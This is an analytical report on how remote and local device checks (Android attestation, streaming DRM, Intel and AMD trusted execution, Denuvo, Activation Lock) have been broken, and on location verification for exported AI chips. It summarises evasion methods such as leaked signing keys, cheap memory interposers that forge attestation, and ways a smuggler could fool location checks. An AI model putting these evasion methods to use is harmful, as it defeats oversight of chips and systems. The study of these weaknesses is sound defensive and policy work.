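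SafetyNet began to use this evidence in 2020, and *Vronicle* reported that Magisk could not defeat the new version. But older phones lacked the hardware, and Google did not want to lock their owners out, so its server fell back on the software checks for those models. Evaders soon made newer phones identify themselves as models without the hardware, so that the server would use the software checks for them too.

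### What Play Integrity tells an app

Google began to retire SafetyNet in 2024 in favour of Play Integrity, according to *ARAP* (2024). Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three labels that Play Integrity can include in its verdict on a phone. "Basic" means only that the check ran on a physical Android device, which its owner may have modified. "Device" means that the bootloader is locked and the phone runs a certified manufacturer's version of Android. "Strong" means that the phone has also had a security update within the last year.

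The app's developer decides how to respond to these labels, and Google doesn't use them to block anyone. A game might put the less trusted phones together on one server, while a bank might ask their owners for further proof of identity. According to Bennett (2025), Microsoft planned to enforce the new "strong" standard by 30 September 2025 in Intune, which companies use to control access to work data on employees' phones.

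Until recently, only the "strong" label required hardware evidence, Android Authority reports, so a modified phone could pass as an approved model and get the "device" label. Google announced stricter rules in December 2024 and applied them to everyone in May 2025. All three labels now require hardware evidence on phones with Android 13 or later.

Google expected about 0.4 per cent of "device" labels and about 14.5 per cent of "strong" ones to disappear as a result. The loss of "strong" labels comes mainly from the new requirement for a recent update, which affects people whose phones no longer get updates as well as evaders. The "device" label also excludes people who install an alternative version of Android. The developers of GrapheneOS, a version designed for security, have complained that their users fail the check while owners of badly outdated phones pass it.

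Google says that apps using Play Integrity have seen 80 per cent less unauthorised use on average than other apps, according to 9to5Google (2024). That suggests the check has some effect, but the size of the effect is unclear because developers who adopt Play Integrity probably take other precautions too, and some evaders may have moved to apps that don't use it.

### When the factory keys leaked

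Once phones had to provide a genuine signature, people trying to evade the check looked for the keys that could produce one and shared them online. Some keys had leaked from phones with a badly designed protected area, and others may have come from manufacturers' files. Altered software on a rooted phone could then use a leaked key to sign a false statement that the bootloader was locked. Google's server received a valid signature and returned the same label it would give an unmodified phone.

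Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates, and a verifier that checks it will reject statements signed with their keys. But revoking a key also cut off honest owners, because many phones shared each key. Google's compatibility rules required this sharing because apps could have used a unique key to track a phone, and they suggested groups of 100,000. If 100,000 phones share a key and 5,000 evaders use a leaked copy, revoking it cuts off 20 honest owners for every evader.

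Sharing a key among many phones also hides misuse. If 100,000 phones share a key, 5,000 evaders add only about 5 per cent to its traffic. If each phone had its own key, even one extra user would roughly double the traffic on that key. Google says it changes verdicts when it sees excessive activity or evidence that someone has compromised a key. Leaked keys are easiest to catch when people post them publicly, because Google can find them too. A small group that keeps a leaked key to itself may go unnoticed for much longer.

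Google can also soften revocation for honest owners. When a phone's hardware evidence is unavailable, Google can issue a temporary verdict based on other signals. This keeps the phone usable, but the temporary verdict rests on weaker evidence.

### Keys that Google issues over the network

Google introduced a better arrangement, remote key provisioning, in Android 12 and said it would be mandatory from Android 13. Each phone creates its own private key in the protected area, and the factory sends Google only the matching public key. Once in use, the phone proves its identity to Google's server and receives short-lived certificates for its attestation keys. A thief who copies the factory's records gets no private keys. Google can stop issuing certificates to one phone without affecting the rest of its production batch. Apps still cannot use the keys to track the phone, because it uses different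 keys for different apps.

If somebody extracts only one of these short-lived keys, the copy works until the certificate expires or Google notices. But an evader who extracts the phone's permanent secret can request new certificates, so only detection stops him. An evader who takes over the protected area while the phone is running doesn't need to extract the secret.

In 2026 an app can therefore get reasonably strong evidence from a recent phone and weaker evidence from an older one. Phones with factory keys did not get the new arrangement, and a key leaked from one of them stays useful until Google revokes it. Phones running Android 12 or earlier also face less demanding rules. Google gives developers a field that reports the Android version so that they can treat old and new phones differently, but warns that it is most reliable on Android 13 or later. A server that uses the field to be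 lenient with older phones is therefore relying on it where it is less reliable.

Apple's equivalent, App Attest, uses a key held in the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a dedicated hardware component, to show that a genuine copy of the app is making the request. *I-HITL* (2026) points out that this proof does not cover the operating system. A service therefore has to assume that the owner hasn't removed the iPhone's restrictions, and cannot check this.

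### Films that only approved devices should play

Streaming companies send films encrypted and release the decryption key only to devices they accept. Most of these companies use Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady or Apple's equivalent. The device then has to prevent its owner from extracting the key or the decoded picture.

*Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) explains Widevine's security levels. At L1, the strongest, the device decrypts and processes video inside its protected area. At L3, it does both in ordinary software. Android does not use the intermediate level, L2. The streaming company sends high-definition video only to L1 devices and a lower resolution to L3 devices. PlayReady similarly has SL2000, which allows software protection, and SL3000, which requires hardware protection.

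Under L1, the manufacturer also installs a small file of secrets called a keybox, according to *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023). The file is encrypted with a key unique to the device, so a company that finds a stolen keybox can refuse only that device.

L3 was broken first. In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan said he had broken it, and the firm Fidus Information Security then claimed to have decrypted an episode of Netflix's *Stranger Things*. *Looney Tunes* (2021) notes that neither published a working tool. The paper also reports that the Scene, an underground network of piracy groups, claimed to copy from Netflix and Amazon Prime using its own break.

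PlayReady's software level also failed. In 2024 Adam Gowdiak of Security Explorations, a Polish research company, reported extracting the identity keys that a Windows computer uses with PlayReady. With them he could obtain the decryption keys for films from several large services, including Netflix. His attack did not cover the hardware level, SL3000. In 2025, however, somebody posted PlayReady certificates online, reportedly including some for SL3000, and Microsoft asked the hosting site to remove them.

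A streaming company that revokes a device's keys loses some paying customers. In *WideLeak* (2022), Gwendal Patat, Mohamed Sabt and Pierre-Alain Fouque showed that several services still supplied films to the Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that no longer received security updates. The researchers could extract the phone's Widevine secrets and save the films without protection. These services could have refused the phone, as some others did. Google also occasionally retires old versions of the Widevine component in web browsers, which affects fewer customers because a browser can update itself.

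Pirated versions of new streaming titles, many in 4K, often circulate on the day they come out. The security levels haven't stopped determined groups, who need only one working method for each film because every customer gets essentially the same picture. Some groups bypass Widevine and PlayReady by recording the signal from the video cable. HDCP is supposed to encrypt that signal, but its master key leaked in 2010.

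A group with a working L1 key has good reason to keep it secret, because the company could revoke a published key. This makes it hard to say how often the hardware level has failed. On Android, each modified phone needs its own valid answer, so revoking a key stops all the evaders who share it. But revoking a Widevine key after a copied film has spread protects only later films.

### Processors that vouch for rented computers

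A company that rents a server usually has to trust the owner, who controls the hardware and the operating system. Some processors reduce the need for this trust by running the customer's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypting its memory. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement identifying the software inside, and the customer checks the signature before sending any data. Intel's SGX protects parts of programs this way. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one.

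In August 2018, researchers broke SGX's attestation with an attack called Foreshadow, which exploited the way Intel processors run instructions before confirming they are needed. The attack needed no equipment beyond the computer itself. The researchers extracted an SGX machine's private attestation key, which let them sign statements about protected programs that were not running. To protect users' privacy, Intel's signature scheme hid which machine had signed, so a verifier could not trace these false statements to a particular computer.

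Intel recovered fairly well because an update could fix the flaw and researchers had reported it before any known misuse. Intel released updates to the processor's internal code, and machines that installed them could get new attestation keys. Verifiers could then reject machines that had not updated.

The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists further attacks on SGX (Downfall, 2023), AMD's system (CacheWarp, 2023) and TDX (two in 2024). Manufacturers generally responded with software or firmware updates.

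### A circuit board between the processor and its memory

Attacks on the memory itself are harder to fix. Intel's early SGX, on personal computers, changed the encryption each time it wrote data, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Servers needed as much as a terabyte, so for them Intel adopted a faster method that always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way. An observer who sees an encrypted value repeat at an address can tell that the original data was the same, and can gradually work out secrets by matching values. AMD's system has the same weakness.

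Researchers exploit this by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Experts had assumed that such equipment was expensive, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000. Three sets of results in 2025 showed that a hobbyist could afford it.

In the Battering RAM attack, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a module that made two memory addresses lead to the same place, which gave them access to protected memory. The module cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University only monitored memory traffic. They extracted SGX's attestation key with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4,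 an older kind of memory.

TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025 by the WireTap team with one new member, extended the attack to DDR5 memory, which the latest processors use. Its equipment also cost less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's provisioning certification key, which the machine uses to certify its attestation keys, from a server that Intel's own service rated fully up to date. With that key they could sign any statement. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted the signing keys of a program running inside a protected virtual machine. Their own account does not describe extracting AMD's attestation key, although some summaries say they did.

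*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these attacks, also called DDRop, which was disclosed in September 2026. The researchers' board drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The board takes minutes to install and, unlike TEE.fail's equipment, runs at DDR5's full speed, which makes it harder to notice. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its cost at under $200. The researchers could forge attestation on TDX, but the effect on AMD's system was more limited.

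| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Nothing beyond the computer | Attestation key of an Intel SGX machine |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under €50 | Access to memory that Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP protect |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key of an Intel SGX machine |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Certification key of a fully updated Intel server; a program's signing keys on AMD |
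| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Forged attestation on Intel TDX |

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. That rules out most outsiders, but the server's owner has both.

A key stolen from one machine can also affect an entire network. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, kept the same master key in the TEE of every computer that processed its transactions. Chuang and colleagues took a secret from one such computer and used it to obtain the master key. The network's privacy therefore depended on each of these computers staying secure.

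### What the attacks meant for Nvidia's GPUs

Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered a confidential mode that encrypts the link to the processor and protects data while the GPU works on it. The GPU signs its own attestation report, but *C8s* (2026) explains that the GPU must be paired with a processor that has a TEE, and that trust in the whole arrangement depends on that processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the customer checks the GPU's report together with a signed statement from the processor.

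Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to make a false statement about the processor, and combined it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this worked because Nvidia's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine. A customer would have seen two valid signatures while the workload ran without protection. The researchers did this with two real applications, including an interface to a language model, into which people could have typed private questions believing that the server's owner could not read them.

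The same gap exists even when no key has been stolen. In 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the encrypted connection that carries it. All seven let an attacker have the customer verify a genuine server, then receive the data at a different one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

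An attestation that passes every test shows that someone can obtain a signature from an accepted key. The signature looks the same whether the key is still in its original chip in the machine doing the work, is in a genuine chip in a different machine, or has been copied out of its chip.

### How the makers replied

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop an attacker with physical access. It cited a paper it had published in 2021 and declined to register the attacks as a vulnerability, but noted that newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that helps against methods like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no mitigations, because SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical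 attacks. Nvidia acknowledged the researchers' findings, according to CyberInsider.

Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves exist to counter. The makers' published documents do support their account of what they promised, but many buyers use attestation because they don't trust whoever holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone's server join based on its attestation, regardless of its location.

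The makers' stated limits don't fully explain which flaws they fix. In December 2025 AMD released a firmware fix for a different attack that also needed physical access, although it said in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack fell outside the same limits. AMD could fix that flaw in firmware, but Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic for now, since the older, stronger design disappeared partly because it was slow.

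AMD also had flaws that attackers could exploit without physical access. Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 on Fabricked, which let a malicious server owner read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation. AMD released a firmware fix for that too. A month later *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors that extracted the permanent seed behind their attestation keys. AMD computes each attestation key from that seed and the firmware version, so that verifiers can reject machines with old, vulnerable firmware. Anyone with the seed can also compute the key for the newest version. AMD cannot then recover as Intel did after Foreshadow, because a verifier can no longer tell an updated processor from one whose seed has leaked.

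### Vouching for the building

A verifier can still revoke an individual processor's certificate, but only after learning that the key was stolen. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a server in good standing, so its status would not have warned a customer. Intel's current certificates identify individual machines, so a verifier might notice if one server appeared to be running in many places. This check would miss a thief who used the key for only one false server.

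The researchers recommend checking where a processor is, so that customers accept only machines in known, secure data centres or only processors on an approved list. Several blockchain projects have begun to do this. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it holds. Intel suggests a method close to this, in which an owner shows during attestation which machines' certificates it holds.

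These defences work when the customer trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings, but they add much less when the suspect is the machine's owner. Someone who smuggles an AI chip controls the room and can open the server, and could keep an untampered chip in an approved country to answer location checks for the smuggled one. A verifier then needs evidence that doesn't pass through the owner, such as an inspection or sales records.

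## Whether remote checks held longer

Players, pirates and phone thieves physically held the device, as the owner of a smuggled chip would. Against them, remote checks did not reliably last longer than local ones before somebody publicly broke them. Remote checks were better at keeping large numbers of unapproved users from getting the protected good, though mainly where the server itself supplied it. Their clearest advantage was that evaders often had to give something up.

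### The cases side by side

In the table, "open" and "closed" describe what happens when the device cannot reach its server, and times are measured from the launch of the product or check.

| Case | Check | Without the server | First public break | What evaders obtained | What they gave up | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP version 1 | Local | Not applicable | September 2010 | Keys that any licensed device accepts | Little, but needed custom hardware | Sue; issue a new version |
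| Xbox 360 disc check | Local | Not applicable | 6 months | Copied games | Online play, if banned | Ban consoles; add new tests |
| Nintendo Switch | Local | Not applicable | 13 months | Control of the console | Online play, if banned | Correct new consoles; ban old ones |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Local | Not applicable | 3 weeks | Faster mining | Newer drivers, in some cases | Change new cards |
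| Xbox One | Local | Not applicable | Over 10 years | Control of the console | Reliability, with the boot-ROM attack | Update the kernel; change new hardware |
| Xbox Live bans | Remote | Open | No single date | Online play until the next ban | Online play, once caught | Ban again |
| Windows volume activation | Token | Open for 180 days | Weeks | All of Windows | Nothing | Change the next version |
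| Denuvo, single activation | Token | Closed at first start, then open | About a month | The whole game | Nothing with a crack; some computer security with a bypass | Strengthen new versions; sue |
| Denuvo, 14-day token | Token | Open for up to 14 days | Perhaps days | The whole game, if hackers' claims are true | Some computer security | The same |
| *Diablo III* on PC | Remote | Closed | Years for most of the game | Most of the game | Blizzard's own service | Sue the imitators |
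| Activation Lock | Token | Closed at setup | 6 years at most | A usable phone | Calls and iCloud, with early tools | Fix new chips; block known tools |
| Android attestation | Remote | App's developer decides | Before 2020 | The app's service | Nothing until revocation | Revoke keys; demand better evidence |
| Intel SGX attestation | Remote | Customer decides | August 2018 | False attestations | Nothing | Issue updates and new keys, but not for the 2025 memory attacks |

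The times to the first public break overlap completely between remote and local checks. The Xbox One's local lock lasted longest, while Windows volume activation was broken within weeks even though it used a server. Some remote checks have no clear date when they were broken. An Xbox 360 owner who stayed offline avoided the bans from the first day, and one whose altered firmware escaped detection in October might lose access in November.

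These products differ in popularity, age and design, so it is more useful to compare a single product with and without its server.

### The Xbox 360, offline and online

The Xbox 360's disc check and the bans on Xbox Live faced much the same hackers. The disc check failed after six months and stayed broken for anyone who kept the console offline. One developer's firmware worked for every owner with the same drive model. Xbox Live had no comparable failure. Modified consoles did get online, but Microsoft could add a test and ban the ones it caught. To get back online, a banned owner then needed the identity of a console that wasn't banned.

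But the disc check protected game sales while the bans protected online play, so bans could reduce copying only by deterring people who wanted to play online. Many owners apparently did not pay for Xbox Live, so a ban mattered little to them. The server also pushed owners to install Microsoft's fixes, but the 2011 reset attack worked even with them installed.

Prado argues that console makers added this kind of dependence on their services after learning that technical protections alone were not enough. He thinks that for owners who value online play, losing access to the PlayStation Network outweighs any benefit of modifying a PlayStation 4. That is plausible for someone with one console, but someone who modifies a second console and keeps it offline avoids most of that loss.

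### Denuvo before and after expiring tokens

Under both designs, Denuvo's server controls whether an installed game can be played. The older token lasted as long as the computer's components stayed the same, while the new one reportedly expires after 14 days. The more frequent contact with the server did not stop the hypervisor bypass, which suggests that such contact is not enough to make a check strong.

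The new check apparently did not hold. The DenuvOwO team said in April 2026 that it had got past the check by falsifying the date. In July the team announced an updated bypass for *NBA 2K26*, one of the affected games, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO выпустили обновления гипервизор-взломов для Monster Hunter Stories 3 и NBA 2K26*. Both statements come from the team, and the July release might use a copy of the game from before the check.

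A full crack removes the check, so expiry does not affect it. The 26 games in Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 include *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Pragmata*, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Pirates could play both around launch through bypasses that required lowering their computer's defences. Those who did not want to do that could wait for the cracks.

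Expiry does make borrowed activations less useful. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes similar borrowing in age checks that store their result on the device. A child needs an older person to pass the check only once and can then use the stored result for a long time. Stronger cryptography hardly helps, because the older person did pass. If results expired after 14 days, the child would have to find a willing adult every fortnight. The same limit would make a pirate borrow a new Denuvo activation just as often.

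This comparison uses three or four games from one publisher, and pirates could already play them before the check was added. A new game that launched with 14-day tokens would be a better test.

### iPhones before and after Activation Lock

iPhone thefts fell after Activation Lock arrived in 2013, but the lock may have caused only a small part of the early fall, and in London the decline did not last.

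Theft figures test the lock only indirectly, because thieves can sell a locked phone for parts. The share of stolen phones that someone reactivates is a more direct measure. If Rowley's figures are right, that share was high until Apple's changes in 2026 and then dropped sharply. That would mean the lock had been failing for most stolen phones until Apple fixed much of the problem, nearly 13 years after launch.

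Nintendo has no similar way to recover the first Switches. Their owners can keep using the boot-ROM flaw without ever contacting Nintendo, whereas an erased iPhone has to contact Apple before anyone can use it normally. But most of the known ways around Activation Lock either avoid the server's check or get its genuine approval. Boot-ROM tools for the iPhone skip the setup screens, a thief who tricks the owner into giving up the password gets Apple's approval, and someone selling parts needs no approval for the phone.

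### What the evader can take away

The early history of software protection suggests that using a server does not in itself make a check stronger, and that these comparisons have a different explanation. Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* describes how hobbyists used a debugger to find and remove every call to a program's protection routines. Licence servers, which appeared in 1988, let a company run a program on, say, 20 of its machines at once. Someone who took the program apart could defeat those too, though this became harder as programs grew, and large firms lost interest in doing so after the industry sued a few of them.

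Anderson's remedy is to keep critical code where the evader cannot copy it, such as in the cloud, on a licence server or in a dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer. The best dongles performed part of the program's calculations themselves. A dongle needs no network, so this remedy does not require a remote check.

Anderson suggested in 2008 that software running on the seller's own servers might be "the ultimate copyright protection", because the customer cannot keep an old version or use it offline. In the 2020 edition he wrote that the industry had moved to this model, which removes the problem of copy protection. This strongly supports using servers, but only for products that can stay on them. *Diablo III* partly fits this model. *SimCity* turned out not to, because the simulation was already on the customer's computer.

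It also matters who controls the verifier. The Nintendo Entertainment System, introduced in 1985, had a chip in the console that continually compared its output with that of a matching chip in the cartridge. If the two differed, the console reset itself every second. Prado recounts that hobbyists cut pins on the console's chip to stop it from triggering resets, and that Atari's publishing subsidiary Tengen built its own version of the cartridge chip. Two decades later, Microsoft similarly exposed its verifier by letting customers run Windows activation servers themselves.

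Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how long online and offline protections last. The nearest current comparison is *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025), which covers the strengths and drawbacks of defences in multiplayer games but doesn't measure how long they lasted. It finds that a server protects a game best when it checks every change before the change takes effect, but this adds work for the server and delays for the player. Many commercial games therefore let the player's computer predict what will happen and have the server correct it afterwards. Defences on the player's computer can observe more, but they threaten privacy and can make the computer unstable.

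### How the cost grows with each device

Rohlf (2024), in an essay on governing AI hardware, argues that each further device should cost the evader about as much to defeat as the last one. Write F for the cost of finding a break, c for the cost of applying it to one device, and n for the number of devices. The average cost per device is:

F/n + c

Suppose one lock costs $1 million to break and then $10 per device, while another costs $100,000 to break and then $500 per device. Unlocking 100 devices would cost $10,010 each with the first lock and $1,500 each with the second. For 100,000 devices, it would cost $20 each with the first and $501 each with the second. The second lock would probably be broken sooner, but it would do much more to stop evasion at scale.

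The keys behind HDCP and the PlayStation 3 made c very small, because one secret worked everywhere. Remote checks that give each device its own identity tend to make c larger. A banned Xbox 360 needed another console's identity to get back online, and a server can detect the same identity appearing twice. But using a server does not guarantee a larger c. Every copy of the Windows activation server contained the same secrets, and a leaked Android key worked on as many phones as could share it without Google noticing. Separate secrets also make local checks harder to break, as they do with parking-garage tokens. Whether devices share secrets seems to matter at least as much as whether the check uses a server.

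### Other explanations for the differences

Attackers put more effort into some products than others. Few people were attacking Denuvo in its best years, and the Xbox One's developer mode may have made people less eager to break its security. Legal pressure can also affect effort, and it reportedly contributed to the DenuvOwO team disbanding. But VGC reports that voices38, whom Denuvo did sue, responded that everything would "continue as normal". The hacker had already released more cracks since Denuvo compiled its list of 26 games.

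Vendors also spent different amounts on their checks. Microsoft had subscription income to help pay for Xbox Live and could keep adding tests for years, while Nvidia gave up its limiter once mining on graphics cards had collapsed. A remote check may therefore outlast a local one because the vendor keeps funding it, rather than because it runs on a server.

The public record probably misses more breaks of remote checks than of local ones, which would make remote checks look stronger than they are. Someone with a boot-ROM flaw can publish it and still use it on devices already sold, but someone with a working Widevine or Android key has a reason to keep it secret, because publication invites revocation.

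Thirteen rows are also too few for statistical analysis, and some cover the same product. Most describe famous products whose protection somebody cared enough to attack, so the table would omit protection that nobody tested and remote checks that worked without attracting attention.

### What CNAS learned from similar technology

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) studies controls built into AI chips and includes a section on the track record of similar technology. Rohlf reports that the section gives good examples and, as a counter-example, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which has largely withstood attacks in recent years. CNAS concluded that existing technology needs strengthening before anyone relies on it to enforce export controls, because companies do not typically design commercial versions to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

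How much the hardware needs to be strengthened depends on the setting. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial uses. Where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent evidence. Without inspections, the hardware would have to resist tampering altogether.

In its December 2024 follow-up, CNAS called the Secure Enclave "highly reliable" and said it helps deter theft by ensuring that only legitimate operating systems run. However, the checkm8 attack let people run unapproved software on older iPhones, and theft figures only modestly support the claim about deterrence. Much of the deterrence also depends on Apple's activation server, so the iPhone is evidence for combining local hardware with a remote check.

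Rohlf doubts that even a good record on phones is much of a guide to export controls. He argues that anyone trying to defeat a control on AI chips would invest far more than people who modify iPhones, and that a state could obtain many chips to practise on. He also expects repairs to be harder than with ordinary software, even with online licensing, because the adversary would hold the device. If he is right, the times in the table are closer to upper limits for an AI chip with similar protection.

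## AI chips that report their location

An AI chip that only reports its location does not stop a smuggler from using it. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a chip that would enforce its own location limit, points out that reporting schemes leave enforcement to the exporter, a regulator or an inspector. Even so, reporting is the remote check closest to wide use on AI chips. Nvidia already runs a location-reporting service, and Congress may soon require something similar.

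### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

The verifier sets up landmarks, which are servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its device identity key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 150 km. For a reply that takes t milliseconds:

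distance ≤ 150 km × t

A reply in 10 ms places the answering key within 1,500 km of the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light is about a third slower in glass fibre, cables take indirect routes, and the chip needs time to sign.

The verifier could draw a smaller circle by assuming that replies travel at ordinary internet speeds. However, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns that someone using dark fibre (a private line free of other people's traffic) could reply faster than the verifier expects. The chip could then be farther away than it seems. The 150 km limit holds for any line.

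Whether a reply is useful depends on how far the landmark is from the relevant border. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply within 12 ms to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur shows that the key is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under one millisecond. A chip that took a millisecond to sign would fail even if it were next to the landmark. O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining timing with other network evidence for chips near such borders.

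Using several landmarks narrows the area. If two landmarks are 2,000 km apart, and one gets a reply in 10 ms and the other in 4 ms, the key must be within 1,500 km of the first and 600 km of the second. On a flat map, those circles overlap in a sliver about 100 km wide and 570 km long.

An evader can slow a reply down but cannot speed it up past the limit. If he adds 2 ms to both replies, the sliver grows to about 700 km by 1,600 km and still contains the chip's true position. Delay can therefore make the chip's location less precise, but it cannot rule out the country where the chip really is. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argues that an unusually large area would look suspicious, but congestion also enlarges the area. A verifier would do better to send many pings and keep the fastest reply, because a chip whose replies are not being delayed on purpose will eventually answer quickly.

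Other ways of locating a chip are more precise but easier to fake. Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but IAPS reports that equipment costing about $200 can imitate the signal. Satellite signals also often fail to get through the walls of data centres, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Internet addresses can also mislead. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a licence for export to China, at addresses that appeared to be Chinese. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that the hardware might be elsewhere and only routing its traffic through China. A smuggler could likewise make chips in China appear to be elsewhere by routing their traffic through another country.

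### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia demonstrated a location feature privately in 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the optional software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. The company released the software as Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available in May 2026.

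The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects readings such as temperature, power use and faults and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Once a day, or on request, the GPU also sends Nvidia an attestation of its firmware. The agent cannot change anything on the machine. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not switch off a GPU it discovered in China this way, though the data might help it work out how the GPU got there.

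The signed evidence covers Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. For Hopper chips, Nvidia relies on a program running on a computer that the owner controls, and the owner could alter the program to deceive Nvidia.

It is less clear how the service now establishes location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly what method it will use in audits. It may be the 2025 timing method.

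Enrolment was voluntary at first. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. Elsewhere enrolment was still optional, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

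On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool to show the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, which chips they hold and where. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as covering some of them. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would also check customers' sites after delivery.

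Nvidia has not said when the rule starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no enforcement procedure or penalty.

Nvidia has leverage over its customers, as Microsoft did with Xbox Live, because it controls something they want. That gives a neocloud hoping to buy the next generation of chips good reason to comply, but not a shell company that buys once and disappears. Such a company may never deal with Nvidia directly, since many chips reach their users through distributors and resellers.

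A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent an American chip in Malaysia without moving it, and every location check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

A law could extend the duty beyond the customers Nvidia chooses. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and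 cover only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law.

The definition of a mechanism includes software, firmware and hardware, as well as periodic audits at the customer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location pings as the options and calls pings the toughest. Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, notes that any one of the options would be enough and that Commerce decides which. The act could therefore take effect without any chip responding to a location ping.

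The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to pass on credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and Commerce would have to study further safeguards. The bill does not require remote disabling. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying the act should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

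By early December 2026 the act had not become law. Its supporters want it included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

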